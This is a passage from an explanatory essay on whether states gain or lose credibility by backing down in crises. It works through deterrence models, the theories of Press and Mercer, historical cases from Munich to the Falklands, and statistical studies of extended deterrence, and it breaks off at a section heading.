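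A challenger may also have a reputation to protect. When the challenger and the defender expect to face each other many times and each is unsure how tough the other is, both may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even if each is nearly certain at the start that it will lose in the short run. A challenger that appears only once has little reason to pretend to be tough, so one that isn't tough will usually stay out. A defender should therefore lose the most by fighting for reputation against a permanent rival, where its conduct in one dispute is also likely to have the most effect on the next.

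### Why a stand proves less when everyone expects one

Once observers know that defenders fight for reputation, they should infer less about a defender's resolve when it stands firm. In the original example, a stand raised the chance that the defender was resolute from 0.4 to 0.667, because irresolute defenders usually backed down. Suppose concern for reputation now leads resolute defenders to stand firm 98 percent of the time and irresolute ones 80 percent. A stand then raises the chance only to about 0.45, because an irresolute defender would probably have stood firm too.

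A retreat is no less damaging than before, since it leaves a chance of about 0.06 that the defender is resolute, slightly lower than in the original example. The defender therefore fights mostly to keep its reputation and gains very little by winning. In the early rounds of Kreps and Wilson's model, tough and weak defenders would both fight, so observers would learn nothing from seeing a fight.

Deterrence can still work under these conditions. The challenger now expects the defender to stand firm with probability 0.87, so he does not challenge. His estimate is high because of the defender's incentives, whatever he thinks of its character. If those incentives disappeared, for example because this was clearly the last dispute between them, his estimate would fall to 0.57 for a defender that had just stood firm, only slightly above the 0.54 for a defender with no record.

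Jervis argued that a retreat could make the next challenge less likely, the opposite of what the domino theory predicts. If other governments expect a state to follow a retreat with a show of firmness, they should be more careful with it afterward. In May 1975, shortly after the American evacuation of Indochina, Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez*. In his account, Washington was anxious to use force to free the ship because it wanted to show that the evacuation did not mean it would abandon its other interests. He compared this to poker. When a player has just been caught bluffing, the others may call him again because he bluffs a lot, or they may fold because they think he no longer dares to bluff.

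In the model, a defender that has retreated is almost certainly irresolute, and irresolute defenders normally stand firm 30 percent of the time. If the wish to repair its reputation raised that to 47 percent, the increase would be enough to deter the evenly balanced challenger. At 60 percent, he would put the probability of a stand at 0.63, higher than before the retreat. The retreat would still harm the defender, which would have to be ready to fight in disputes that it would otherwise have conceded, and a historian who counted only later challenges would miss that harm.

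Barry Nalebuff's *Rational Deterrence in an Imperfect World* (1991) offers a way out of Jervis's paradox by requiring observers' beliefs to fit what governments would choose. In his model, governments have different hidden costs of intervening, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A government intervenes if its cost is below *x* + *a*/2, where *x* is the visible benefit of intervening and *a* is the weight it puts on reputation. If *x* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, governments with costs below 0.4 intervene, so observers estimate an average cost of 0.2 for those that intervene and 0.7 for those that don't.

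If the weight on reputation triples, governments with costs up to 0.8 intervene. The average cost is then 0.4 among governments that intervene and 0.9 among those that stay out, so intervening helps a government's reputation less than before and staying out hurts it more. The reputational reason to intervene is the weight times the gap between the two averages. The gap is still 0.5, so this reason also triples, from 0.2 to 0.6. Nalebuff notes that this result comes from spreading the costs evenly. Intervening could hurt a government's reputation if observers took it as a sign of insecurity. They could not go on believing this if the visible benefit were large enough that the most resolute governments would intervene regardless of reputation.

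Jervis doubted that researchers could learn much about a particular crisis from such models, since the best strategy in them is often to choose at random between fighting and yielding. Nalebuff replied that the theory predicts how often each should happen, and that researchers could test this prediction by comparing many conflicts.

### When the defender can't afford every fight

The inequality above treats fighting as a one-time loss for the defender. The political scientist Daniel Treisman objected in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that a defender has limited resources, and that fighting one challenger can leave it with less to deter the next. A government may therefore concede something to one rival to save its strength for another.

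The same model can illustrate his point, though the numbers are again invented. The defender faces challenger A now and challenger B later, and B would lose as much from a fight as he would gain if the defender backed down. If the defender fights A, there is a 20 percent chance that the war leaves it unable to fight B, and B knows this. With full transfer, B thinks the defender is willing to fight with probability 0.70 and able to with probability 0.8, so he expects a fight with probability 0.56 and does not attack. With no transfer, B learns nothing about the defender's willingness from its stand against A, so he expects a fight with probability 0.54 × 0.8, or 0.43, and attacks.

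If the defender gives in to A instead, it keeps all its forces, and B does not attack as long as *r* is below 0.21. Fighting A deters B only when *r* is above about 0.53. If *r* is between those values, B attacks whether or not the defender fought A, so the defender should decide about A on the merits of that dispute alone. If the chance that the first war leaves the defender unable to fight a second is more than about 29 percent, fighting A cannot deter B even with full transfer.

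A government in this position should add to *c* the loss from any challenge that its exhaustion makes more likely. The United States ran this risk in Korea, where a stand that impressed the Soviets could also tie down troops needed in Europe.

The argument for conceding is weaker when the concession changes the balance of power. If A gains a port, a tax base or a route into the defender's territory, the defender may be weaker against B than if it had fought. Conceding also saves no resources if A soon returns with another demand, and A is the challenger with the most reason to expect another demand to succeed. Treisman's reasoning therefore applies best when the defender can satisfy one challenger with something that isn't strategically valuable and the next challenger is a different kind of opponent with a different kind of claim.

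## Do leaders judge threats by present power and interests?

In these models, challengers think a defender is less resolute after it retreats. The political scientist Daryl Press searched government records for signs that real leaders reason this way in a crisis and found very few. His *Calculating Credibility* (2005) sets out his current-calculus theory in detail.

On this theory, a leader facing a threat asks whether the adversary could carry it out without unacceptable losses and whether it has enough at stake to want to. He believes the threat if both are true and doubts it otherwise, regardless of whether the adversary has bluffed or kept its word before. He would doubt a great power's threat to go to war over a fishing dispute because the great power has too little at stake, and a small country's threat to invade a great power because the small country is too weak.

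Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*, quotes Press as saying that power and interests drive a country's credibility "at least during crises." Press's doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), concluded more broadly that countries should not fight to build a reputation for credibility. That follows only if reputation also does little to prevent crises from starting.

### What Press looked for

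Press tested his current-calculus theory against *past-actions theory*, the view that leaders judge an enemy's credibility by its history of keeping or breaking commitments. If past-actions theory is right, an adversary should lose credibility whenever it fails to carry out a threat, and officials explaining why they doubt it should mention that failure. If current-calculus theory is right, credibility should rise and fall with the military balance and the stakes, and officials should talk about forces, likely losses and interests.

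He used records that officials did not write for the public, including official transcripts and declassified memos, according to a sympathetic opinion piece in HuffPost. These are better evidence than the public statements Hopf used, since officials deciding whether to risk a war have more reason to be candid with each other than with the public.

The cases are also favorable to past-actions theory. The same governments confronted each other several times within a few years, mostly over the same part of Europe and often under the same leaders, so a reputation from one crisis should have carried over easily to the next. If Soviet bluffs over Berlin in 1959 did not make Americans doubt Soviet threats over Berlin in 1961, it is hard to see why an American defeat in Vietnam would have made Moscow doubt American threats in Germany.

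### Germany in 1938 and 1939

In 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which the peace settlement had demilitarized, and in March 1938 it annexed Austria. Britain and France objected both times but did nothing more. That September, at a conference in Munich, they agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the fortified border region of Czechoslovakia. If past-actions theory is right, German leaders should have found British and French threats less believable after each concession.

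*The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) found that German leaders believed British and French threats while those countries had the military advantage, and dismissed the threats once the balance had shifted toward Germany. In the summer of 1938, after Germany had remilitarized the Rhineland and annexed Austria, some senior officers still expected a war they could lose. Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's General Staff, foresaw a general war if Germany attacked Czechoslovakia, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. His successor, Franz Halder, told Allied interrogators that Germany had only 21 divisions in 1938, while the Czechs had 45 well-trained ones, Time reported. Halder was defending himself after Germany's defeat, and he also claimed that officers had been about to arrest Hitler. But prosecutors at Nuremberg cited an August 1938 diary entry that described similar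 doubts among the generals, according to a transcript on the history site PHDN.

On August 22, 1939, ten days before the invasion of Poland, Hitler told his commanders why he thought Britain and France would probably stay out (Hitler 1939, *Address to the commanding generals, on the decision to attack Poland*). He said both had obligations to Poland that neither was in a position to meet. Britain could send at most three divisions to the continent and had only 150 anti-aircraft guns. France was short of men and its artillery was out of date. He expected a blockade to fail because the East would supply Germany with grain, coal and metals. German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler’s Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)* adds that he had worried most about the Soviet Union joining Britain and France, and that Stalin had agreed to a pact only the day before.

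All of that fits current-calculus theory. But Hitler also told the commanders, "Our enemies are little worms. I saw them in Munich." He called the British and French leaders below average and reminded his audience of the risks he had taken in the Rhineland. Press answers, and The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* repeats, that the military balance drove much of German reasoning. He may well be right, since Hitler spent far longer on guns and supplies than on Munich. But the time Hitler gave each subject is a poor guide to how much it influenced him. He said he had called the commanders together partly to strengthen their confidence. They already knew what had happened at Munich, and nervous officers would have wanted to hear about British anti-aircraft guns. More than one version of the speech exists, so its exact wording is uncertain.

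The concession at Munich also changed the military balance. Czechoslovakia, a local domino in the terms used earlier, lost its border fortifications, and in March 1939 Germany occupied most of what remained of the Czech lands. By August, the divisions that had worried Halder were gone. Backing down had therefore made Britain and France's later threats less credible, even if no German drew any conclusion about their character. Current-calculus theory also predicts that a concession will weaken later threats when it hands over that much power.

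Britain and France declared war on September 3. Hitler had correctly judged that they could do little for Poland, but he had thought they would probably stay out. This suggests that an adversary's interests are harder to judge than its forces.

### Berlin, 1958 to 1961

American, British and French troops held West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to make it a "free city" on terms that would have put it largely under East German control. According to George and Smoke's (1974) summary of his note, the Soviet Union would let East Germany control access to the city if there was no adequate agreement within six months. The Western governments refused to leave. In May 1959, according to a CIA history, the Soviet government withdrew the deadline and joined a conference of foreign ministers. At Vienna in June 1961, according to the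 National Security Archive's *The Berlin Crisis*, Khrushchev demanded a solution by December, but that deadline also lapsed.

If past-actions theory is right, Western officials should have discounted the second deadline because Khrushchev had dropped the first. Press instead found in American and British archives that Soviet credibility grew between 1958 and 1962, despite years of unfulfilled threats. He would expect this if officials were responding to the growth of Soviet power.

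Khrushchev may not have broken his word in 1959. George and Smoke point out that his note was ambiguous and could mean that talks only had to start within six months, which is how he explained it privately two days later. Talks did start, so an official who accepted that reading would not have seen a broken threat.

A rise in credibility can also hide a loss of reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Western officials in 1958 saw a 20 percent chance that Khrushchev would carry out his threat. By 1961, stronger Soviet forces would have raised this to 50 percent if he had carried out every earlier threat, but his actual record kept it to 35. His credibility grew, but by 15 points less than it would have with a perfect record. Press's finding rules out a reputational effect large enough to cancel the growth in Soviet power, but not a smaller one.

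The growth in Soviet power is less clear toward the end of the period. In the autumn of 1961 a new intelligence estimate sharply cut the number of long-range missiles that Americans thought the Soviet Union had. The military writer Gresham says the estimate made Kennedy newly willing to take risks. Press would expect this response to present power, but then the estimate should also have lowered Soviet credibility, which by his account kept growing into 1962. He could reasonably answer that even a few missiles could destroy American cities. But a historian who decides afterward which measure of power mattered can make the theory fit either outcome.

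In the spring of 1959, some Western analysts watched the KGB base at Karlshorst, in East Berlin, for signs that the Soviets were leaving. By the end of June they could see that few would go, and the CIA's *On the Front Lines of the Cold War* explains that this helped them gauge Khrushchev's threat to make a separate peace with East Germany. They were checking whether he was preparing to carry out the threat, not judging it by his record or his power and interests.

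The American and British archives also show only how Western officials judged Khrushchev, whereas Schelling worried about how Soviet leaders judged Americans. According to an Atlantic Council account, Kennedy's inaction when the Berlin Wall went up encouraged Khrushchev to hold maneuvers that simulated a war over the city and to resume nuclear tests. The evidence that Khrushchev was delighted at the time is his son's recollection, and Khrushchev may have planned some of these steps anyway. If the account is right, though, he drew the kind of lesson that Americans feared.

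### Cuba

By September 1962, when the Soviet government issued its warning about Cuba, Khrushchev had let two Berlin deadlines pass. Past-actions theory implies that Kennedy's advisers should have suspected another bluff. Press found that they did not judge Soviet credibility by past Soviet behavior. During the missile crisis that October, they worried that Khrushchev would answer an attack on Cuba by moving against West Berlin.

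However, officials can fear a threat even if they think it is unlikely to be carried out. When nuclear weapons are involved, a record of bluffing can lower their estimate of the risk without changing their decision. Suppose a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm and an air strike on Cuba would gain 30. If the advisers see a 10 percent chance that a strike leads to nuclear war, the expected harm is 100 units. If years of Soviet bluffs persuade them to halve that chance, the expected harm is 50, still more than the gain. They hold back in both cases and probably sound equally alarmed in the minutes of their meetings.

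CIA analysts seem to have both feared and doubted Soviet threats over Berlin. They took any apparent move against Western rights very seriously but, according to the CIA, also believed that Moscow would try hard to negotiate before carrying out Khrushchev's threats. They did not dismiss the threats, but they may have discounted them a little.

The same American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputations. *The Politics of “Credibility”*, in The American Conservative, quotes Press on the contradiction that leaders who ignore an enemy's past actions assume the enemy will study theirs. The article suggests that they may see their opponents as more aggressive and irrational than themselves. If Press is right about how leaders judge others, their fear is a mistake, and governments have made large sacrifices to impress rivals who were judging them by their military power.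 But the leaders may be right about their rivals and unaware of how much the past shapes their own judgments.

### Estimating what an adversary wants

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who found that countries which back down face more challenges, argue that setting reputation against interests is misleading. Analysts can count an adversary's tanks, but they have to infer how much it cares about a city or how many deaths it would accept, partly from what it has given up before. In the previous section's model, the challenger's belief about the defender's type is a belief about how the defender weighs the stakes against the losses from fighting. After a retreat, the challenger may say only that the defender has no real interest in places like this one. A historian who takes him at his word would count that as support for current-calculus theory, even if the challenger inferred the lack of interest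 from the retreat.

In his speech, Hitler inferred Britain's interests from its conduct, which is the kind of reasoning Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe. He said that Poland had asked Britain for a loan to rearm and that Britain had offered only credit for buying British goods. He concluded that Britain did not really want to support Poland, since it would not risk 8 million pounds there after putting half a billion into China. This conduct was a recent financial decision about Poland itself, so the example is weak evidence about whether retreats elsewhere matter.

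Press accepted that a leader's use of an adversary's record to assess its interests would be evidence that reputation matters. His critics doubt that he looked hard enough for such evidence, because he focused on whether officials cited earlier crises when making their forecasts.

*Fighting for Credibility* (Harvey and Mitton 2016) makes a similar objection and also doubts that cases from the 1930s and the Cold War reveal much about American threats to much weaker states. Nobody doubts American power in those disputes, so the adversary mainly has to guess whether Washington cares enough to use it. Harvey and Mitton argue, for example, that lessons from Bosnia (1992–1995) carried over to the 1999 Kosovo crisis. But they agree with the critics that fighting solely for a reputation for resolve is foolish.

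If any statement about interests can reflect a reputation, then leaders' silence about the past can never count against the argument about interests. Some interests are also obvious without any record. Western officials did not need to study Khrushchev's earlier conduct to know that he cared about a Western outpost in the middle of East Germany. Past conduct should matter most for remote places whose value to the defender is unclear, so Press's European cases are a poor test of the argument, and small islands like Quemoy would be a better one.

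### Before and after the Falklands invasion

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, offers another reason why officials in a crisis might not mention the past. He argues that they concentrate on new information, such as military movements, because they have known the adversary's record for years. That record has already shaped their expectations and, if they started the crisis, their decision to start it. Minutes of their meetings may therefore hardly mention the record even if everyone's initial estimate depended heavily on it. Stalin's remark to Kim Il Sung about American restraint in China fits this pattern, since he made it months before the Korean War.

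Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 is a clearer example. Argentina had tried for decades to recover the islands, a British colony about 8,000 miles from London, but Britain would not force the islanders to accept a transfer. Before the invasion, Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez looked at Britain's earlier colonial disputes and thought that since the Suez crisis of 1956 it had always made deals instead of using force. Most recently, in his view, it had abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. The military government concluded that Britain would not fight for the Falklands, which had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants.

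Argentine officials discussed these precedents before they invaded. During the crisis, they repeatedly said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight. A researcher who read only the records from the weeks before the British fleet arrived would find a judgment about Britain's present interests but no direct sign of the precedents behind it.

The case suggests that leaders can draw lessons from a very different crisis. Suez was a quarter of a century earlier, on another continent, with a different adversary and a different prime minister. Like the Falklands, it involved a British position left over from empire. The case is weaker evidence of how much the lesson mattered. The islands' distance from Britain, their tiny population and Britain's recent decision to withdraw its only regular naval patrol ship from the area also suggested that Britain would not fight, so the Argentine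 government might have invaded without thinking about Suez. Costa Méndez's reading of Suez was also odd, since Britain did use force there and stopped under American pressure. He may have picked his examples to support a conclusion he had already reached. Britain sent the fleet and retook the islands in June.

### What document would settle it?

Strong evidence against current-calculus theory would be a document showing that officials in a crisis changed their forecast because of an adversary's earlier retreat, while their view of its forces and stakes stayed the same. One example would be a memorandum from the summer of 1961 advising Kennedy to ignore the December deadline because Khrushchev had dropped the last one. Costa Méndez's reasoning comes close, but he was thinking about the future before any crisis had begun, and Press made his claim only about crises. Costa Méndez's reasoning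 does count against the broader advice that a reputation is never worth fighting for, because a government that seemed more likely to fight might not have been invaded.

If Fearon is right, leaders' silence about an adversary's record is weak evidence against reputation during a crisis, but it would be much stronger evidence in calmer times, when governments have little new information and the record should be most prominent in their assessments. It would seriously weaken the case for reputation if peacetime planners regularly ignored an adversary's retreats, or listed them and then set them aside on the grounds that different interests were now at stake.

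Comparing estimates of the same adversary from shortly before and shortly after a conspicuous retreat would be even more informative. If the forecast stayed the same while forces and stakes had not changed, the observers learned nothing from the retreat. Such pairs are hard to find because governments often retreat when something else has changed. Western estimates of the Soviet Union from early and late 1959 may come closer than most, although an analyst who thought Khrushchev had only wanted talks would not have seen a retreat.

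## Do observers blame a retreat on character or on circumstances?

Two analysts who agree that a government retreated may disagree about why. When Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline in 1959, one could have concluded that he was a bluffer by nature, and another that the offer of a conference gave him a good reason to stop, as it would have given most leaders. Only the first would have had grounds to doubt his next threat in quite different circumstances. Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) builds a theory of reputation on this difference.

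The theory comes from *attribution theory*, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behavior. It distinguishes *dispositional* explanations, which point to the actor's lasting character, from *situational* explanations, which point to circumstances that would have led most people to do the same. If an employee misses a deadline, her manager may decide that she is careless, or may learn that her child was in the hospital. If he thinks she is careless, he has a reason to expect more missed deadlines, but the child's hospital stay gives him very little basis for predicting her behavior once the child is well.

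Psychologists have long argued that people rely too much on character to explain what others do, a tendency they call the fundamental attribution error. The NIDS review by Maeda notes that this error was particularly important to Mercer's argument. By itself, the error would make reputations easy to acquire, because observers would see every retreat as cowardice and every stand as courage. Mercer's theory adds that observers attribute unwelcome conduct to character and welcome conduct to circumstances. For example, a man who loses an argument with a neighbor thinks the neighbor is stubborn, but if the neighbor gives in, he thinks the neighbor had no choice.

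Mercer treats a reputation as a judgment of character, so a situational explanation cannot support one. Governments usually want their allies to stand firm and their adversaries to back down, which gives four predictions:

| Who acts, from the observer's side | Stands firm | Backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Unwelcome, so observers look to character. It can earn a reputation for resolve. | Welcome, so observers look to circumstances. It rarely earns a reputation for weakness. |
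| Ally | Welcome, so observers look to circumstances. It rarely earns a reputation for resolve. | Unwelcome, so observers look to character. It can earn a reputation for weakness. |

If Eisenhower had abandoned Quemoy in 1958, this theory predicts that Chinese leaders would have been pleased and would have thought that nobody fights a nuclear war for such a small island. They would have learned little about whether he would defend Taiwan. The Nationalists would have been dismayed and thought the Americans unreliable. Since he stood firm, the theory predicts that Chinese leaders thought the Americans belligerent and expected them to be so again, while the Nationalists thought Washington was only looking after its own interests and remained anxious about the next crisis. Cold War officials worried most about what a retreat would teach Moscow and Beijing, but the theory predicts the least damage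 there.

### Does the table make reputation worthless?

The publisher of Mercer's book summarizes its finding as "a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for." The four predictions alone don't imply that. In the earlier model, standing firm raises the forecast probability that a defender will stand firm next time from 0.54 to 0.70, and retreating lowers it to 0.35. If adversaries blame retreats on circumstances, only a stand changes their forecast, so standing firm instead of retreating raises it by 0.16. If allies attribute stands to circumstances, only a retreat changes their forecast, and the difference is 0.19. For an unbiased observer, the difference would be 0.35. The bias therefore leaves about half the reputational reason for fighting.

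Mercer needs a further claim to get from there to the publisher's conclusion. He could argue that adversaries usually think the worst of a government already, so one more stand hardly changes their minds, or that observers may call a government weak without using that opinion to predict what it will do. Both claims are about how real observers behave, so they need evidence from cases.

### Three crises before the First World War

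Mercer compared his theory with deterrence theory in three crises that 1914-1918-online's *The Way to War* ranks as the major ones from 1898 to 1914.

- **Morocco, 1905–06.** Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier and spoke up for Moroccan independence, to obstruct French plans to control the country. The French cabinet forced out its foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, who had wanted to resist. But at the conference that followed, Germany found itself almost alone and accepted terms that favored France.
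- **Bosnia, 1908–09.** Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, which it had occupied since 1878. Russia backed Serbia's protests until Germany demanded that it accept the annexation. The Russian army had not recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and Russia gave way.
- **Agadir, 1911.** Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to extract compensation for French expansion. Britain publicly supported France, and Germany settled for territory in the French Congo.

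These crises suit the test because allies and adversaries watched the same retreats. Deterrence theory implies that Russia's concession in 1909 should have lowered everyone's opinion of Russian resolve. If Mercer is right, German and Austrian officials should have talked about Russia's unready army, while French and British officials should have talked about Russia's unreliability. *Credibility and War Powers* (2014), an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that these crises, like Press's cases, are also a favorable test for deterrence theory because the same governments kept confronting each other over similar issues.

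The Entente powers' judgment of Germany fits the theory. According to the essay's summary of Mercer's findings, Britain, France and Russia attributed Germany's retreats to circumstances. So far as they considered the past at all, they thought Germany would be more likely to carry out its next threat because it had lost before. They reasoned like the poker players in Jervis's example who fold against a player who has been caught bluffing. This finding supports Mercer against deterrence theory, but it doesn't support the view that observers ignore the past, because observers who expect a beaten rival to fight next time are still using its past to predict its future.

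A remark by the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, fits this pattern less well. On December 4, 1912, during the First Balkan War, he told the German ambassador that Russia could not accept a second humiliation like that of 1909 and would fight for Serbia if Austria attacked, according to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014). Russia was Britain's partner and had backed down in 1909, so Grey should have blamed its character and expected it to back down again, but he predicted the reverse.

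Grey wanted Germany to restrain Austria, so he had a reason to say this whether or not he believed it. Since Britain had not wanted a war over Bosnia, he may also have been relieved when Russia yielded in 1909. If he was, the theory predicts a situational explanation, and his remark fits. But it fits only because the historian is free to decide afterward what Grey had wanted. To test the rule properly, a historian has to use evidence other than observers' explanations of the outcome to establish what they wanted.

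Governments are also hard to sort into allies and adversaries. A British official judging Russia in 1905 was not judging an ally, because the two countries settled their colonial quarrels only in 1907, between the first crisis and the second. The crises themselves helped to create the Entente.

Mercer's later work on the Korean War shows why it matters whether observers wanted the outcome. Secretary of State Acheson believed that the Western European allies were close to panic over whether the United States would act. But *Credibility and War Powers* recounts that the British cabinet put Korea fourth on its agenda and that some ministers could not find it on a map. The French feared that the Americans would be too resolute and start a world war over a place of little strategic importance. They did not want this firmness, so by Mercer's rule they should have attributed it to American character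 and expected more of it. The United States could then have earned a reputation for resolve with an ally, which the table lists as rare, but it would not have reassured that ally.

### The exchange of 1997

In 1997 the journal Security Studies published articles by Paul Huth and Dale Copeland criticizing the theory, along with Mercer's reply, "Reputation and Rational Deterrence Theory." The main issue was whether observers learn from past conduct roughly as deterrence theory assumes.

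Defenders of deterrence theory can object that a situational explanation may also carry over to the next dispute. If Russia yielded in 1909 because its army was unready, and the army was still unready a year later, an adversary who blamed circumstances should have expected Russia to yield again. Mercer can reply that, by his definition, this forecast does not depend on reputation, because the adversary could have assessed the Russian army without the crisis. That reply works for armies, but it is weaker when the retreat itself reveals the circumstance, such as a cabinet's private fear that war would bring revolution. Outsiders could not have known about that fear beforehand, and it might well last for years.

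Huth raised another difficulty when he asked whom the observer is drawing conclusions about. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, list the leader, the party, the government and the nation as possibilities. The character of one can be a circumstance for another. A German official who thought in 1905 that the French cabinet was timid was judging those ministers' character. For France as a country, a timid cabinet was a circumstance that the next election could change. Mercer's rule does not determine which level observers will choose.

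Rationalists reply that observers may follow Mercer's pattern without any wishful thinking. Dafoe and colleagues argue that people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also interpret evidence in light of what they already believe. Suppose French officials think there is a 90 percent chance that Germany is resolute and a 20 percent chance that Russia is, and both back down. Under the earlier model, the chance that Germany is resolute falls only to 56 percent, so its government is probably resolute but didn't care enough about this dispute. The chance that Russia is resolute falls to about 3 percent. The officials' prior beliefs alone would lead them to blame circumstances for Germany's retreat and character for Russia's, as Mercer predicts.

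The two accounts make different predictions when an observer already thinks an adversary is weak. By Bayes' rule, the adversary's retreat confirms that opinion. By Mercer's rule, the observer should attribute the retreat to circumstances because it is welcome. In a speech, Hitler expressed contempt for the leaders he had met at Munich, explaining a very welcome concession by their character. This favors the Bayesian account, though a single speech is weak evidence.

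Mercer also objects more generally that the rationalists' reasoning never ends. In Jervis's poker game, a player caught bluffing can safely bluff again if he knows that the others now expect him to be honest. But they may foresee that and call him, and he may foresee that in turn. *Credibility and War Powers* quotes Mercer as saying that "there is no logical place to stop." Game theorists stop at the point where each side's beliefs fit the other's best choice, as in Nalebuff's model. But that requires both sides to understand the situation in much the same way, which rival governments in a crisis may not do.

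### Does psychology support the rule?

Some research on attribution supports Mercer's predictions about adversaries. In 1979 the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed that people explain a disliked group's bad acts by its character and its good acts by luck or circumstances. But his argument also implies that people credit their own group's good acts to character and excuse its bad ones. If officials think of allies as part of their own group, this is the opposite of what Mercer predicts about allies.

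Bertram Malle's 2006 analysis of 173 studies bears on the rule less directly. He found almost no general tendency for people to attribute others' conduct to character more than they do their own. The tendency did appear for bad events, and it reversed for good ones. Mercer needs this pattern, but the studies compare observers with the people who acted, so it may arise simply because people flatter themselves when they explain their own successes and failures.

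Other work suggests that expectations matter at least as much as wishes. Herzberger (1979), in *The Attributor's Unprompted Use of Strength and Direction of Consensus Information*, asked participants to read about everyday situations and imagine themselves or an acquaintance behaving well or badly in them. Participants gave more situational explanations when the person did what most people would have done. If the same holds for Quemoy, both friends and enemies would blame circumstances for a retreat from an island that hardly any government would fight for. The experiment does not test Mercer's rule directly, because "desirable" there meant socially approved, while Mercer means that the observer wanted the behavior.

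*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007), a study of real adversaries, contradicts both of Mercer's predictions about them. It examines how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s on. It argues that their biases led them to see weakness when a superpower withdrew, although they welcomed the withdrawal, and to deny it credit for resolve when it stood firm. The paper still supports Mercer's practical advice, though for a different reason: a superpower cannot impress people who are determined to think it weak. But militants who need recruits have a reason to describe their enemies as cowards, so the study may be better evidence of their propaganda than of how they expected superpowers to act.

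The rule may therefore describe a real bias, but the evidence that it governs how officials judge other states is thin.

### A narrow claim and a sweeping one

Mercer's distinctive claim is that a government's adversaries rarely conclude from its retreats that it is weak. His theory requires past conduct to matter in two of its four cases, when adversaries stand firm and when allies back down, though it is often cited as proof that past conduct doesn't matter in international politics. It is also compatible with the finding that countries which won earlier disputes are challenged less.

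Mercer's statements vary in scope. Dafoe and colleagues quote his conclusion in the book that "people do not consistently use past behavior to predict similar behavior in the future." The word "consistently" leaves room for reputations that form some of the time. In 2013, arguing against going to war to preserve credibility, he asked whether leaders assume that others who were irresolute before will be irresolute again. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel 2013) quotes his answer: "No; broad and deep evidence dispels that notion." He made no exception there for allies, although his theory requires one.

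The exception would have mattered in the Syrian crisis that year. If the United States failed to enforce its red line, the 1996 theory predicts that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would attribute this to American war-weariness or a reluctant Congress, and would infer little about whether the United States would carry out its next threat. America's partners in the region who wanted the strikes would conclude that it was unreliable. An official who accepted the theory could therefore ignore the warning that dictators everywhere would be emboldened, but would still have to weigh the damage to America's reputation among its partners.

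## Are states that back down challenged more often?

If Mercer is right that adversaries rarely think less of a government after it retreats, countries that back down should be challenged no more often than similar countries that don't. Researchers can test this by counting challenges, but most early studies counted the outcomes of crises already under way, where the effect of a reputation is hardest to see.

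### Studies of crises

In *extended deterrence*, a government threatens to fight to protect another country. Huth and Russett collected 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984). The threats worked more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the country it was protecting, and when the local military balance favored the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference.

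Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) examined 58 cases in which a defender tried to stop an attacker that had already threatened a country under its protection. Huth classified the defender's behavior in its previous confrontation as bullying its opponent into retreating, giving in under pressure, or bargaining firmly but flexibly to a stalemate. He found that a defender's past conduct toward other countries had no effect on whether its threat worked, but its conduct toward the same challenger did. Threats were significantly less likely to work if the defender had given in to that challenger last time or had bullied it.

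The first half of that result supports the Cold War strategists, at least between the same two adversaries. But Fearon, in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), noticed a problem in the coding. Huth used a yes-or-no variable for each of the three kinds of past conduct, and all three were "no" if two countries had never had a crisis. The statistical model therefore compared defenders that had given in with defenders that had no history with the challenger. Testing whether giving in harms a reputation requires comparing it with standing firm in an earlier crisis.

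When Fearon reran the analysis, all three kinds of past conduct had negative estimates, including the firm but flexible bargaining that Huth had expected to help. The estimate was −3.01 for giving in, −2.32 for bullying and −1.21 for a stalemate, where a lower number means that the next threat is less likely to work. Gaps this large would appear about one time in three even if all three had the same effect. The important difference was between cases with an earlier crisis, where threats failed in 18 of 40, and cases without one, where they failed in 2 of 18.

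Fearon's explanation is that challengers choose their crises. Even a defender that gave in during an earlier crisis showed that it cares about the issue, because it resisted for a while first. A challenger that comes back anyway already expects resistance and wants the prize enough to risk it, so a threat is unlikely to change its mind. His model also predicts that threats should fail more often when there are reliable advance signs of the defender's interest. Three of the four signs in Huth's data fit this prediction, with trade the exception. Defenders were more likely to fight for allies and nearby countries, yet their threats on behalf of those countries failed more often. Fearon (2002) later argued more generally that threats made after a challenge are most likely to fail when they are relatively most credible.

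This doesn't show that past retreats are harmless, because with only 40 pairs that had a history, the test could easily miss a real difference. The estimate for giving in was also the worst of the three. Fearon himself wrote that the defender's past conduct may matter, and Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) note that scholars still know little about how a defender's observable characteristics affect what challengers learn from its actions in a crisis.

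Other early results are mixed. Vesna Danilovic found that, among the major powers, a defender's interests in the dispute predicted successful deterrence better than its reputation did. Joseph Grieco studied repeated challenges between 1918 and 1994. Countries that had not used force in an earlier crisis were more likely to be challenged again by the same opponent, as reputation theory predicts, but countries that had lost were less likely to be. Perhaps the losers had already given the opponent what it wanted.

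Mark Crescenzi asked in 2007 what states learn from a rival's disputes with third parties. He found evidence that states gain reputations, but these were reputations for violence, which may alarm other countries as easily as deter them. In data on all pairs of states from 1817 to 2000, a history of conflict between two countries raises the odds of war between them. Studies of retreats therefore have to separate the effect of backing down from the effect of having had a dispute at all.

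### Counting challenges

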